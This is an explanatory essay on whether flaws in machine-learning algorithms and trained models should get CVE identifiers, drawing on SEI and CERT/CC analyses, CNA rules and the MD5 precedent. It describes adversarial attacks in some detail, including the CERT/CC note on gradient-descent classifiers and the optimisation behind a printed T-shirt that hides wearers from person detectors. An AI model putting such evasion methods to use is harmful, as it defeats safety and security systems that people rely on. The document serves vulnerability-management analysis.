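# Are Machine-Learning Flaws Vulnerabilities? The Analyses of the Software Engineering Institute and CERT/CC

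## What do security teams mean by a vulnerability, a weakness and a fix?

A software vulnerability is, roughly, a fault that lets someone do what the owner of a computer system meant to prevent. Over several decades, the software industry has built a shared system for naming such faults, rating their severity and getting them repaired. Machine learning, a set of statistical methods that infer patterns from data, has introduced a different kind of fault. A sticker on a stop sign can make an image classifier misidentify the sign. A user can get a chatbot to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Since 2020, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) have asked whether the same system should handle these flaws.

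What counts as a vulnerability determines who has to do work. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, the CVE ID, and many organisations have a policy of promptly repairing anything that has one. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) described how this came about in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, the SEI paper that opened the discussion. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries with a CVE ID, and when federal rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, readers usually take that to mean those in the database. Commercial scanners work similarly. A scanner that finds a web server running version 2.2.31 of the Apache software looks up the version and reports CVE-2017-9788. Spring and colleagues concluded that daily work depends more on CVE IDs than on vulnerabilities themselves.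 The one exception they saw was website owners, who work largely from lists of general mistakes.

US federal agencies may now have only days to fix a vulnerability. A directive issued in June by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), bases the deadline on four factors: whether the affected machine is exposed to the public, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control a successful attack gives them, and whether anyone is already exploiting the vulnerability. When all four factors point to high risk, the agency has three days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Evidence of exploitation comes from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue lists CVEs, according to a CISA alert reposted in Cal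 Poly's *Feed aggregator*, so a flaw without a CVE ID cannot be included.

Defenders have little capacity to handle new kinds of entry. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogue's vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. These figures come from a post explaining the directive, which Jonathan Spring, lead author of the 2020 paper and now a senior technical adviser at CISA, wrote with a colleague. The number of CVE IDs is also growing fast. The programme issued about 20,000 in 2019. By mid-September 2026 it had published more than 67,000 for the year and was forecast to reach 96,000 by the end of December, according to *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026). AI tools that find bugs account for much of the rise. The programme nearly lost its US government funding in 2025, and *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*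 (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's part in it into law.

### CERT/CC's definition

The SEI is a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense. Its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities since 1988. A coordinator is a third party that takes reports from the people who find vulnerabilities, passes them to the suppliers who can repair the product, and often publishes an advisory. CERT/CC is also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), one of the organisations that may assign CVE IDs. In 2020, about 120 CNAs worked under the MITRE Corporation, the non-profit that leads the CVE programme. The programme gives CNAs a good deal of discretion over what counts as a vulnerability, so CERT/CC's own definition can affect which flaws receive CVE IDs.

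CERT/CC's public documentation page *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is the set of rules, written or assumed, about what a system must not let anyone do. For example, the rule that strangers may not read a customer's mail holds even if no one has written it down. CERT/CC's list of possible causes includes software defects, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment, so a program can contain a vulnerability even when all its code does what the programmer intended.

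The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CERT/CC quotes for comparison, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that a threat could exploit. An analyst using this definition looks for something wrong inside the system, while one using CERT/CC's asks whether someone can break a rule and doesn't need to find the cause first. CERT/CC's definition is therefore easier to apply to machine learning, where researchers can often show that a model misbehaves well before they can explain why.

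Householder, a co-author of the 2020 paper, had earlier used an extreme example to illustrate environmental causes. *Systemic Vulnerabilities* (Householder, 2014), a set of slides for a talk, presents a mock security advisory from 1902 warning that the Flatiron Building in New York has inadequate defences against 315,000 pounds of aluminium carrying 16,000 gallons of kerosene at 500 miles an hour. The Wright brothers did not fly until the following year. In 1945 a bomber hit the Empire State Building. The city's towers had become exposed to this danger because aeroplanes now existed, not because anyone had weakened the buildings. Householder asks at what stage the Flatiron's developers should have built in a defence, and how harshly anyone should judge them for leaving it out.

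Spring and colleagues applied this point to machine learning, arguing that machine-learning systems had no vulnerabilities involving stickers on stop signs before there were self-driving cars. A classifier from 2005 might have been just as easy to fool, but no car would have driven through a junction as a result. Calling something a vulnerability therefore doesn't blame the designer, who may have had no way to foresee the danger. The same model can also be vulnerable in one product and harmless in another.

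This definition is so wide that an analyst free to imagine attackers and unwritten rules could find a vulnerability in almost anything, including an office building. In practice, CERT/CC is narrower. Its documentation mainly covers software and products built on software, and its working description of a vulnerability is "an undesirable, exploitable, and likely unintended feature" that lets attackers do things they otherwise could not. Much of the dispute is over whether a model's susceptibility to being fooled is a feature in this sense.

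### How specific, and how abstract

MITRE's *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (2009) called the field's terminology "woefully garbled and inadequate", and in 2020 Spring and colleagues still found MITRE a bit inconsistent about what a "weakness" is. To sort out the terms, they placed every vulnerability on two independent scales.

Statements about a vulnerability can be more or less specific. The most specific ones describe a single deployed copy, such as one server running the affected version of a program. Spring and colleagues call this an instance, and a company finds instances when it scans its own machines. More general statements describe the vulnerability in the product, which all those copies share. CVE IDs refer to vulnerabilities at this level, and the VU numbers under which CERT/CC publishes its Vulnerability Notes usually do too. CVE IDs and VU numbers do not match one to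 one, because a single note may cover several CVE IDs or a problem outside the CVE programme's scope.

The broadest category is the weakness, a type of mistake that can produce vulnerabilities in any number of products. MITRE catalogues weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a hierarchy that runs from ten very general "pillars" down to specific errors. MITRE describes the middle-level entries as mostly independent of any one technology but detailed enough to suggest ways of detecting and preventing the mistake. Programmers can learn from a CWE entry what to avoid, but it doesn't include a fix that an administrator could install.

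The buffer overflow shows how the levels relate. It occurs when a program sets aside a block of memory for some data, fails to check the length of what comes in, and writes past the end of the block. An attacker who chooses the excess data may crash the program or take it over. Buffer overflow in general is a weakness. The overflow recorded as CVE-2018-10055, in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, is a vulnerability in a product. An affected version of TensorFlow running on a company's server is a deployed copy, which the company has to deal with. If two web browsers each contain a buffer overflow, the overflows get separate CVE IDs because each needs its own repair.

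The other scale describes what is vulnerable, from a particular setup of a program to the abstract method behind it. Who has to act depends on where that thing falls on the scale.

| Level | Example | Who has to change something |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A Linux machine on which any user can overwrite the core programs | The administrator |
| Implementation | The buffer overflow in TensorFlow, CVE-2018-10055 | The supplier of the code |
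| Protocol | A flaw in the design of Bluetooth, CVE-2019-9506 | The standards body, then every maker of Bluetooth products |
| Algorithm | Collisions in the hash function MD5, CVE-2004-2761 | Everyone whose protocol or product relies on MD5 |

Most CVE IDs are for implementation flaws. Configuration errors seldom get one, since nothing is wrong with the product itself. Very few CVE IDs are for flaws in algorithms, and the most important precedent for machine learning is MD5, a hash function. A hash function computes a short fingerprint from a file of any length, and other software uses the fingerprint to check that a file or a certificate is genuine. The check works only if nobody can produce two different files with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision. Researchers learned to produce collisions for MD5, and in 2008, when the attacks had become practical, CERT/CC published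 a note on them, VU#836068.

MD5's vulnerability lies in its mathematics, so even a correct implementation contains it. Every protocol that uses MD5 inherits the vulnerability, and so does every product that uses one of those protocols. Spring and colleagues thought MD5 was probably the most recent case of this kind that vulnerability managers had handled. Designers could avoid the vulnerability by switching to a stronger hash function.

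### Algorithm, model and system

People use "the AI" to mean at least three different things in machine learning. A learning algorithm is the mathematical procedure that produces a model from data. The most common is gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors on the training examples. The trained model, which the 2020 paper calls a "model object", is the output of that procedure. It has a version, it can stay on a server for years, and thousands of people may download it. The ML system is the model plus the hardware and software used with it. In a self-driving car, the system includes the cameras, the software that prepares their images, the model that recognises signs, the monitoring tools, and the controls that act on the result.

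Attackers can target any part of a machine-learning system. Spring and colleagues give the example of the benchmark data that operators keep to check whether a model's performance is slipping. An attacker could tamper with this data, without touching the model, so that a model that still works well appears to be failing. This could trick a poorly funded operator into paying to retrain it.

Much of what can go wrong in an ML system is an ordinary software flaw. The existing process can handle a buffer overflow in TensorFlow as it would in any other program. The supplier corrects the code and releases a new version, which users install. The hard cases are those in which a model makes a mistake even though all the surrounding code works as written. If a sticker causes an image classifier to misread a stop sign, a programmer has no faulty line to correct. The error comes from numbers that the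 learning algorithm set during training, and in 2020 researchers could not say which code to change or which algorithm to use instead. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* makes a similar distinction between the traditional problems of software, all of which AI systems have, and others that may arise from training algorithms, training data, models and the way people use them.

Spring and colleagues set aside fairness and other qualities that engineers do not usually count as security, though a model that treats one group of applicants worse than another may do serious harm.

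### From finder to patch

Security teams distinguish between a fix and a mitigation. A fix removes the vulnerable code, usually with a patch, or retires the system that contains it. A mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place but makes an attack less likely or less harmful. For example, Windows machines share files through a protocol called SMB, and standard advice is to allow access to that service only from a trusted local network, not from the internet. This keeps most attackers from reaching SMB but doesn't repair any vulnerability in it.

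The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association, divides vulnerability handling into six services: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. The 2020 paper takes its structure from FIRST's *CSIRT Services Framework v2.0* (CSIRT stands for computer security incident response team). Few teams provide all six. An ordinary vulnerability, such as a new buffer overflow in a popular machine-learning library, would pass through the services roughly as follows.

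First, a researcher discovers the vulnerability by feeding the library malformed files until one crashes it, a technique known as fuzzing. Teams also find vulnerabilities while investigating break-ins or reading what others have published. The researcher then sends a report to the supplier, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, or both. At intake, staff acknowledge the report, open the attached file in isolation in case it is an attack, check whether they already have a case open on the same problem, and decide how urgent it looks.

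During analysis, an expert confirms that the overflow is real and looks for its root cause, here a missing check on the length of an input. FIRST expects the supplier, who knows the code best, to write the patch. If the patch will take a while, the analysts may recommend a mitigation, which FIRST describes as a temporary solution. For example, they may recommend refusing files from unknown sources.

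Coordination can happen at the same time, since other companies may have built the same library into their own products and need to know about the vulnerability. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as gathering information from finders, sharing it among stakeholders, and disclosing the vulnerability and its mitigations to an audience that includes the public. More informally, CERT/CC describes CVD as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". In traditional computing, most suppliers and researchers have settled on giving the supplier some time to prepare a patch before anyone publishes. The participants also agree on a publication date, so that one company's announcement does not expose another's customers.

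Disclosure happens on that date. The advisory describes the overflow and its impact, gives the CVE ID that a CNA has assigned, and lists the version that fixes the flaw. It usually includes a severity score, most often from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

Response is the work of deployers, the organisations that run the software. Their IT staff generally do it, and FIRST thinks a coordinator is unlikely to take part. The staff search their inventory for the affected versions, or use a scanner to find them, and install the patch. The next scan finds a newer version number, and the CVE ID drops off the list of open work. If the staff cannot install a patch, they use a mitigation instead. FIRST advises recording anything they can neither fix nor mitigate as an accepted risk.

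## Is a flaw in a learning algorithm a vulnerability?

Spring and colleagues used a thought experiment to consider what would change in each of the six services, from discovery to response, if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. They considered learning algorithms first, then individual trained models. Researchers had been publishing attacks on learning algorithms since at least 2004, and one tracker counted more than 1,900 papers after 2014, but few researchers wrote in terms that a security team would recognise. Spring and colleagues hoped to get the two groups talking by creating a "trading zone", a setting in which groups with different cultures exchange things that both value. CVE IDs seemed useful to trade because security teams already organise their work around them.

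### The test case

For the experiment on algorithms, they used a real vulnerability note, VU#425163, which the CERT Coordination Center had published in March 2020. Three of the paper's four authors wrote the note with a colleague. According to the note, anyone who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained by gradient descent can force it to make mistakes of their choosing. This was the only note CERT/CC had issued on a machine-learning algorithm, and it has no CVE ID.

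The note includes a formal version of the claim. A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in a photograph, and assigns it a label y. A neural network does this using a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. Developers train the network by searching for the θ that minimizes the average error on the data. Finding the best θ is often computationally intractable, so they use gradient descent to find one that is good enough. An attacker who has the trained network and an input x can then find an input x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary" amount ε but receives an entirely different label.

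Here ε makes more sense as a small budget, such as a change to a photograph that a person would not notice, because "arbitrary" can't be meant literally. A network's internal scores change continuously with its input, so any input that it labels without a tie is surrounded by a small region in which the label stays the same. If ε is smaller than that region, the attack fails. Researchers like small budgets because they keep the mathematics tractable. Spring and colleagues doubted that real attackers would respect them, since someone who can alter a file at all can usually alter all of it. Attackers in the physical world have different constraints. A sticker on a road, for example, has to work after a camera photographs it and software processes the picture.

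CERT/CC gave three examples of what an attacker could do. An attacker who supplies an audio clip can make speech-recognition software transcribe it as any text they choose. Someone wearing specially made spectacle frames can make facial-recognition software identify them as someone else of their choosing. Researchers used stickers on the road to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes on a closed course in March 2019. Such attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

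In the note, CERT/CC said it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial inputs to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. This makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. CERT/CC also recommended defence in depth, which means surrounding the model with further protections. Some researchers had proposed cleaning up the inputs or hiding the gradients that attackers use, but neither works against an attacker who knows about the defence.

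It is less clear that gradient descent causes the flaw. The note attributes the flaw to this algorithm but does not compare networks trained with it to networks trained in other ways. If those other networks were just as easy to fool, the flaw would belong to neural networks, or to learning from examples in general, and an ID for gradient descent would identify the wrong cause.

### What an ID would change

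CERT/CC had already published its warning, so the experiment is about what a CVE ID would add. Discovery would hardly change, except that many academics would count as finders of vulnerabilities. Each distinct algorithm would get its own ID, as two browsers do when both contain a buffer overflow. Models and products that use the same algorithm would share its ID. Few learning algorithms are widely used, so the new IDs would add only a small percentage to the CVE programme's yearly total.

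Intake would be harder because analysts would need new skills, though Spring and colleagues thought a specialist team could supply them, as such teams already do for industrial control systems. Everyone would struggle to rate severity, because an algorithm has no single setting in which to judge the harm. A trial calculation gave VU#425163 the maximum score of 10.0.

Security teams would then have to find out which of their systems used the algorithm. Companies already struggle to list the software libraries inside the products they buy, and suppliers rarely reveal how they trained a model. Some might refuse because they consider the choice of algorithm a trade secret. A scanner that reads version numbers could not detect the algorithm either, so staff would have to annotate their inventories by hand. Coordinators would have no list of suppliers to contact. The researchers, who usually publish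 without notifying anyone, would wonder why a problem they had discussed for years now needed an identifier.

Spring and colleagues imagined that the ID might have no effect because nobody would match it to a deployed system, or that organisations might learn exactly which of their systems were vulnerable but have no fix to install. In the outcome they considered more measured, owners would realise how much risk they had taken on and reconsider whether they needed the system or whether it needed more protection. If researchers later found a fix, it would also reach those owners sooner.

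These are predictions, and the last one is optimistic. VU#425163 already gave owners the information they would need to reconsider. An ID would add an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, which would bring pressure for a prompt repair. Both the extra attention and the extra burden would come from that entry.

### Owner, policy and impact

Spring and colleagues next asked whether CERT/CC, as a CNA, could justify giving the note an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* in force in 2020 gave CNAs three tests for accepting an issue as a vulnerability. A CNA must accept an issue if the product's owner considers it a vulnerability (rule 7.1.1). It should accept an issue if it determines that the issue violates the product's security policy (7.1.2). It may accept an issue that is new and has a negative impact (7.1.3).

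The first test requires the algorithm to have an owner. For a protocol, and for some algorithms, a standards body maintains the specification and can speak for it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical documents that define much of the internet, did this for the hash function MD5. No organization does it for gradient descent. The basic method for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s and has many variants. Spring and colleagues considered treating the researchers who wrote the original papers as the supplier, but thought it a poor fit, since no one expects them to maintain anything. They did not see the lack of a supplier as much of a problem, because CNAs also identify vulnerabilities in abandoned software.

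The wording of the rules supports them. Under 7.1.1, an owner's agreement is enough for a flaw to count as a vulnerability, but the rule doesn't require it. Without an owner, a CNA has to rely on the other two tests.

For the second test, Spring and colleagues suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rates might serve as its security policy. An attacker could violate that policy by supplying enough otherwise rare inputs to push errors above those rates. They conceded that security analysts would find a statistical policy hard to reason about.

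Imagine a bank that uses a classifier to check photographs of identity documents when people open accounts online. The bank accepted the classifier because it made errors on 1% of a test set. A fraudster then learns to prepare photographs of forged documents so that the classifier passes 90% of them. If the bank receives 10,000 applications a day and the fraudster sends k of them, the expected number of errors is

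0.01 × (10,000 − k) + 0.9 × k = 100 + 0.89k.

Ten forgeries a day would raise the expected number of daily errors from 100 to about 109. About nine criminals a day would be opening accounts, but the bank could not detect the attack from its error rate, because chance typically moves the daily count by about ten in either direction. With 100 forgeries a day, the overall error rate would be only 1.89%.

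Whether the fraudster has violated a security policy depends on what the 1% means. If it describes the test set, the bank has measured the error rate on ordinary inputs and has no guarantee about inputs designed to deceive. If it is a limit on each day's errors, ten forgeries exceed it slightly. But the bank could comply again by reducing the error rate for honest customers to 0.91%, while the fraudster still succeeded nine times out of ten, so the limit doesn't protect the bank from fraud.

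The bank also has a rule, perhaps unwritten, that applicants must not be able to choose the classifier's verdict. An applicant who deliberately does so even once breaks the rule. CERT/CC's definition covers implicit policies, so the flaw passes the second test, and this argument is stronger than the one Spring and colleagues proposed. An error rate by itself is a performance requirement. It becomes a security policy when someone states it for hostile inputs, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of forged documents pass, however the forger prepares them.

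However, the bank's unwritten rule applies to the bank's product. Gradient descent has no rule about who may choose a model's output, and a program that sorts its owner's holiday photographs may not have one either, even if its developers trained it the same way. Rule 7.1.2 refers to a product's security policy, so an analyst who applies the rule to an algorithm has to take the policy from somewhere else.

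Newer rules complicate the bank's case. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, CNAs should not usually treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. The bank's classifier detects forgeries, and the bank knew it was imperfect. The rules make an exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques, which might cover a detector that misses 90% of prepared forgeries. The rule seems to be about security tools, so it probably doesn't apply to a model that reads road signs.

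The third test, negative impact, is easier to pass but carries less weight, because it allows but does not require a CNA to accept an issue. Spring and colleagues reasoned that an attack would have no security impact on some systems that use gradient descent, but very likely would on others. CERT/CC's examples of speech, faces and cars support this. Spring and colleagues concluded that their best case combined the second and third tests with the discretion that the programme gives to CNAs.

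### One ID or thousands

Under the rules, two vulnerabilities generally get separate CVE IDs if a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. Rule 7.2.5 covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on a shared specification or function. If there is a secure way to use that specification or function, each implementation that fails to do so gets its own ID. Otherwise, they all share a single ID. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate IDs.

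Spring and colleagues illustrated the difference with floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with fractional parts. A computer stores such a number with a limited number of digits, so small errors are unavoidable, but programmers know how to work safely despite them. The recommendations in the Software Engineering Institute's *Floating Point (FLP)*, part of its guidance on secure programming in the language C, include avoiding floating-point numbers when a calculation must be precise, detecting errors when they occur, and checking inputs for exceptional values.

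A programmer who gets this wrong can create a vulnerability. MITRE's *CVE-2006-6499* describes a Firefox function that overwrote memory instead of stopping if a plug-in had reduced floating-point precision. An attacker could use this to crash the browser. Firefox 2.0.0.1 and 1.5.0.9 fixed the fault without changing floating-point arithmetic, so the ID belongs to Mozilla's products under the first branch of the rule.

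Spring and colleagues knew of no equivalent guidance for gradient descent in 2020. A developer could follow every recommendation and still produce a model that an attacker could fool. Spring and colleagues therefore chose the second branch, which requires a single ID for the algorithm.

This depends on what counts as using an algorithm securely. If it means training a model that no attacker can fool, nobody knew how to do it. But CERT/CC's warning applies only where an adversary can interact with the model. A factory that shows a classifier only pictures from its own locked production line is arguably using gradient descent securely. On that reading, the first branch applies, and each vulnerable implementation needs its own ID. A CNA unable to decide between the readings would also assign separate IDs, because the rule favours them in cases of doubt.

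Rule 7.2.4 also supports separate IDs, because it requires different IDs for products that do not share code. Spring and colleagues set the rule aside because it deals with shared code, and two implementations of an algorithm may have no code in common. They had a reason to prefer Rule 7.2.5, which is more specific about shared specifications, but the case for a single ID is weaker than they made it appear.

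Spring and colleagues found the remaining rules easy to apply. CERT/CC may assign IDs to vulnerabilities that it coordinates, so the note was within its scope (7.3). The note was public and had no earlier ID, and gradient descent, though nobody licenses it, is available to everyone and runs on systems that customers control (7.4). They read rule 7.4.8 as requiring CNAs to ignore reasons that are not on the list, and concluded that VU#425163 deserved a CVE ID. The rule's actual wording is that CNAs "should not" consider other factors. A CNA that refused an ID for some other reason would therefore be departing from a recommendation, though its parent organisation should assign the ID if someone appealed.

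They did not discuss the introduction to rule 7.4, which says that CVE IDs exist to help two or more parties communicate about a vulnerability, and that a CNA should not assign an ID if doing so would not help them communicate. Their whole argument for a trading zone is that assigning IDs would help people communicate. But they also predict that researchers would be confused and scanners would find nothing, which suggests that IDs might not help, at least at first.

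### The analysts' objections and the case of MD5

When the authors discussed the result with CERT/CC's analysts, several people in the group disagreed. They thought VU#425163 and similar issues belonged in the CWE, which already had an entry (CWE-1039) for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. The group's three main objections were that nobody owns the algorithm, that some models are far more exposed to attackers than others, and that organisations would have to fix something that cannot be fixed. The authors could not decide whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change, and the paper ends without a recommendation.

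The CERT Coordination Center's *MD5 vulnerable to collision attacks* (2008) describes the history of MD5, the earlier algorithm with a CVE ID. Cryptographers described a weakness in 1996 and produced practical collisions in 2004. In December 2008 researchers used collisions to forge a certificate that let them pose as a certificate authority, one of the organisations that browsers trust to vouch for the identity of websites. CERT/CC published its note on 31 December. The ID followed on 5 January 2009, according to the NVD's *CVE-2004-2761 Detail*. It came from MITRE, and CERT/CC's note lists none. Researchers are likely to ask why VU#425163 should get an ID so late, and MD5 shows that an algorithm's flaw can be public for years before anyone gives it one.

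#### Nobody owns it

The IETF was something like an owner of MD5, but MITRE did not need the IETF to accept the flaw before assigning an ID. The IETF published its revised advice, *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, in 2011, two years after the ID appeared. The owners of affected products did not accept the flaw as theirs either. Microsoft wrote in *Research proves feasibility of collision attacks against MD5* (2008) that this was not a vulnerability in a Microsoft product. It listed no affected software, planned no security update and advised certificate authorities to stop signing with MD5.

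The official record for MD5, MITRE's *CVE-2004-2761*, has "n/a" in the fields for supplier, product and version. MITRE's record for the Firefox bug has "n/a" in the same fields, even though Mozilla owns Firefox, so these entries don't prove that an ID needs no owner.

The lack of an owner was therefore not a good reason to refuse an ID, but it does affect what happens afterwards. The most dangerous use of MD5 was by a fairly small group, the certificate authorities, and Microsoft could contact them and urge them to change. Most had already moved to a newer hash function, SHA-1. Gradient descent has no such group, because its users include anyone who trains a neural network. CERT/CC notified no suppliers of VU#425163 because the note described no specific product.

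Spring and colleagues also considered patents as a guide to ownership. A company can patent a specific model for a specific purpose but not a general statistical method such as logistic regression. They did not resolve the question to their own satisfaction.

#### Exposure varies

Some of the group pointed out that a model may never receive an input from an attacker, so the use of gradient descent doesn't show that anyone can exploit the system. Likewise, a system's use of MD5 didn't show that it could be exploited. The IETF ruled MD5 out for digital signatures, which depend on collisions being infeasible, but saw no urgent need to replace HMAC-MD5, which combines the hash with a secret key to authenticate messages. According to the NVD, certificates already signed with MD5 were not at risk either. The risk from ordinary vulnerabilities also depends on the system, since a flaw in a web server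 matters less on a machine with no connection to the internet. Security teams deal with this by checking their own systems after the ID is assigned.

The objection is a stronger argument against assigning a single ID. If many models trained by gradient descent are safe because no attacker can reach them, then there is a secure way to use the algorithm. Under Rule 7.2.5, CNAs would then assign IDs to the vulnerable implementations, which would produce more CVE IDs than the proposal the objection opposes. The MD5 entry seems to conflict with this strict reading, since MD5 also had acceptable uses and still received one ID, but MITRE assigned that ID more than a decade before the 2020 rules.

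#### Organisations could not comply

The only remedy for VU#425163 was defence in depth, so staff told to fix everything with a CVE ID would have an item they could never remove from their list. The comparison with MD5 fails here. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) wrote in both notes that it knew of no practical solution, but in the MD5 note it then advised readers to stop using MD5. Developers could do so because other hash functions did the same job, and although replacing MD5 took work, especially on older hardware, it could be finished. CERT/CC did not advise anyone to stop using gradient descent, which would have meant giving up the usual way of training neural networks.

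SHA-1 was the next hash function to receive an ID. The NVD entry for MD5 had described SHA-1 as "still secure", and Microsoft had encouraged certificate authorities to adopt it. NVD's *CVE-2005-4900 Detail* (2016) describes the same kind of flaw in SHA-1. Spring and colleagues had thought the MD5 case was probably the last of its kind, but this entry is more recent. SHA-1 was probably in a large number of products across the industry, so NVD started without a complete list and planned to add products as people identified them. The description also includes a warning that "the existence of an identifier is not, by itself, a technology recommendation".

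A CNA could attach the same sentence to an ID for gradient descent, which would make clear that nobody was ordering organisations to abandon neural networks. It is doubtful that this would help, because the ID itself triggers the policies that cause the trouble, and an auditor may never read the description. However, staff only have to act on an ID once someone has matched it to one of their systems, and Spring and colleagues expected scanners to be unable to do this. Most of the burden would therefore fall on organisations that kept careful records of their models, since those without such records might not notice that the ID existed.

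Under the rules, the lack of a fix was never a reason to refuse an ID. But as a prediction about what security teams would do with the ID, this objection is the most convincing of the three, and the MD5 example does not weaken it.

The choice between a CVE ID and a CWE entry was also less stark than the disagreement implied, because a flaw can have both. MD5 has its own CVE ID, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009), a page that tracks changes to the MD5 entry, shows that the entry gained the label CWE-328 (use of weak hash functions) in May 2026. A flaw in gradient descent could likewise have both. The analysts wanted to avoid the ID because of the work that comes with it.

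### The rules in 2026

The CVE Program has since rewritten its rules, and most of the relevant changes favour assigning IDs. Its definition of a vulnerability now includes CERT/CC's phrase about violating "an explicit or implicit security policy". CNAs must not decide a case solely on the type of technology, and the rules name artificial intelligence and machine learning among the examples. CNAs should also assign IDs whether or not a fix is available. The rules cite the MD5 entry as an example of how changes over time, in that case faster computers, can turn an existing algorithm into a new vulnerability. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign an ID so that people can identify and discuss the issue, which is much the same reason Spring and colleagues had wanted one.

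Two other provisions weigh against giving an algorithm an ID. The definition also describes a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness "in a Product", and every CVE record must identify at least one product that is or might be affected. The 2020 rules already required the name of a product and its affected or fixed versions, but Spring and colleagues did not address that requirement. A CNA that wanted to give VU#425163 an ID today would have to argue that gradient descent is itself a product or name a product that uses it.

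## Is a flaw in one trained model easier to treat as a vulnerability?

A trained model resembles a product more closely than a learning algorithm does. It has a version and may stay in use for years, and an organisation can list it among its assets, though in 2020 few did. It also has a publisher whom a coordinator can contact. Spring and colleagues therefore left gradient descent, the subject of VU#425163, without a CVE ID in their second thought experiment and considered giving IDs to trained models instead.

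### The T-shirt

Their example was an imaginary identifier, "CVE-tee", for a real printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from software that detects people in video. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed the shirt, described in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, to fool two widely used detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. Earlier attacks had used rigid objects such as spectacle frames and cardboard, but a shirt is harder to design because cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves, which distorts the pattern.

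To measure the wrinkling, the researchers filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked its corners through about 2,000 frames of video. They could then simulate how any other print would look on the moving cloth. A computer searched for the pattern δ that minimised

(1/M) Σᵢ E[f(xᵢ′)] + λg(δ).

Here xᵢ′ is one of the M frames with the pattern added to the shirt. For YOLOv2, f is the highest probability the detector assigns to any "person" in the frame, and E averages it over simulated wrinkles, lighting and other conditions. The last term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

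An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector missed the wearer but still found a person in ordinary clothes. When the researchers added the pattern to video digitally, it succeeded in 74% of frames against YOLOv2 and 61% against Faster R-CNN. The printed shirts succeeded in 57% and 47% of frames, respectively. An older pattern, designed for cardboard, succeeded in only 18% against YOLOv2 when printed on a shirt. The new shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees off centre. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

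These rates are per frame, so they overstate how well the shirt would hide an intruder. One detection might be enough to trigger an alarm. If frames were independent, YOLOv2 would miss the wearer ten times in a row with a probability of 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The real figure is higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but whether the shirt works still depends on how the rest of the ML system uses each detection.

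Xu and colleagues did not release their code or specify which model files they had attacked, but they reported that both detectors had been trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. From this, Spring and colleagues inferred that the shirt affected at least two published models, the COCO-trained versions of Faster R-CNN in the torchvision library and YOLOv2 distributed with the Darknet framework.

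They did not test either file. In the original experiment's simulations, a pattern designed for one detector fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. Two versions of Faster R-CNN trained on the same photographs are presumably more alike than Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, but an analyst would still have to run the pattern on the files before listing them as affected.

This result also suggests that CVE-tee should be split into two IDs. The two models come from different projects, and the maintainers of one could replace it without changing the other. The CVE rules generally call for separate IDs in such cases.

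It is also unclear whether the entry should cover one pattern or a model's general susceptibility to printed clothing. Hu, Huang and colleagues later made T-shirts, skirts and dresses that fooled detectors from many angles (*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, 2022). The new fabric would need another ID if CVE-tee covered only the original pattern, but the maintainers might never be able to close an entry that covered all such clothing.

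### Open IDs and reluctant researchers

In 2020, Spring and colleagues believed that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner had defended it. Every ML system would therefore have open CVE IDs from the day of its release. They thought this might be useful as a warning to think carefully before using a model where security matters. But if every model has such an ID, having one doesn't help a buyer choose between models.

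CNAs could avoid this by assigning IDs only for demonstrated attacks, as with CVE-tee. Models that outsiders can download would then probably have the most IDs, because attacks are easier to develop with full access to a model. A proprietary model might have none only because few people could examine it.

Staff would also have to find all the copies. Faster R-CNN first came out in 2015 for the programming environment MATLAB, and its creators later published a Python version. Other developers have since written versions for several machine-learning frameworks. Many of these come with models trained on COCO, and tracing everything derived from those models would be a large task.

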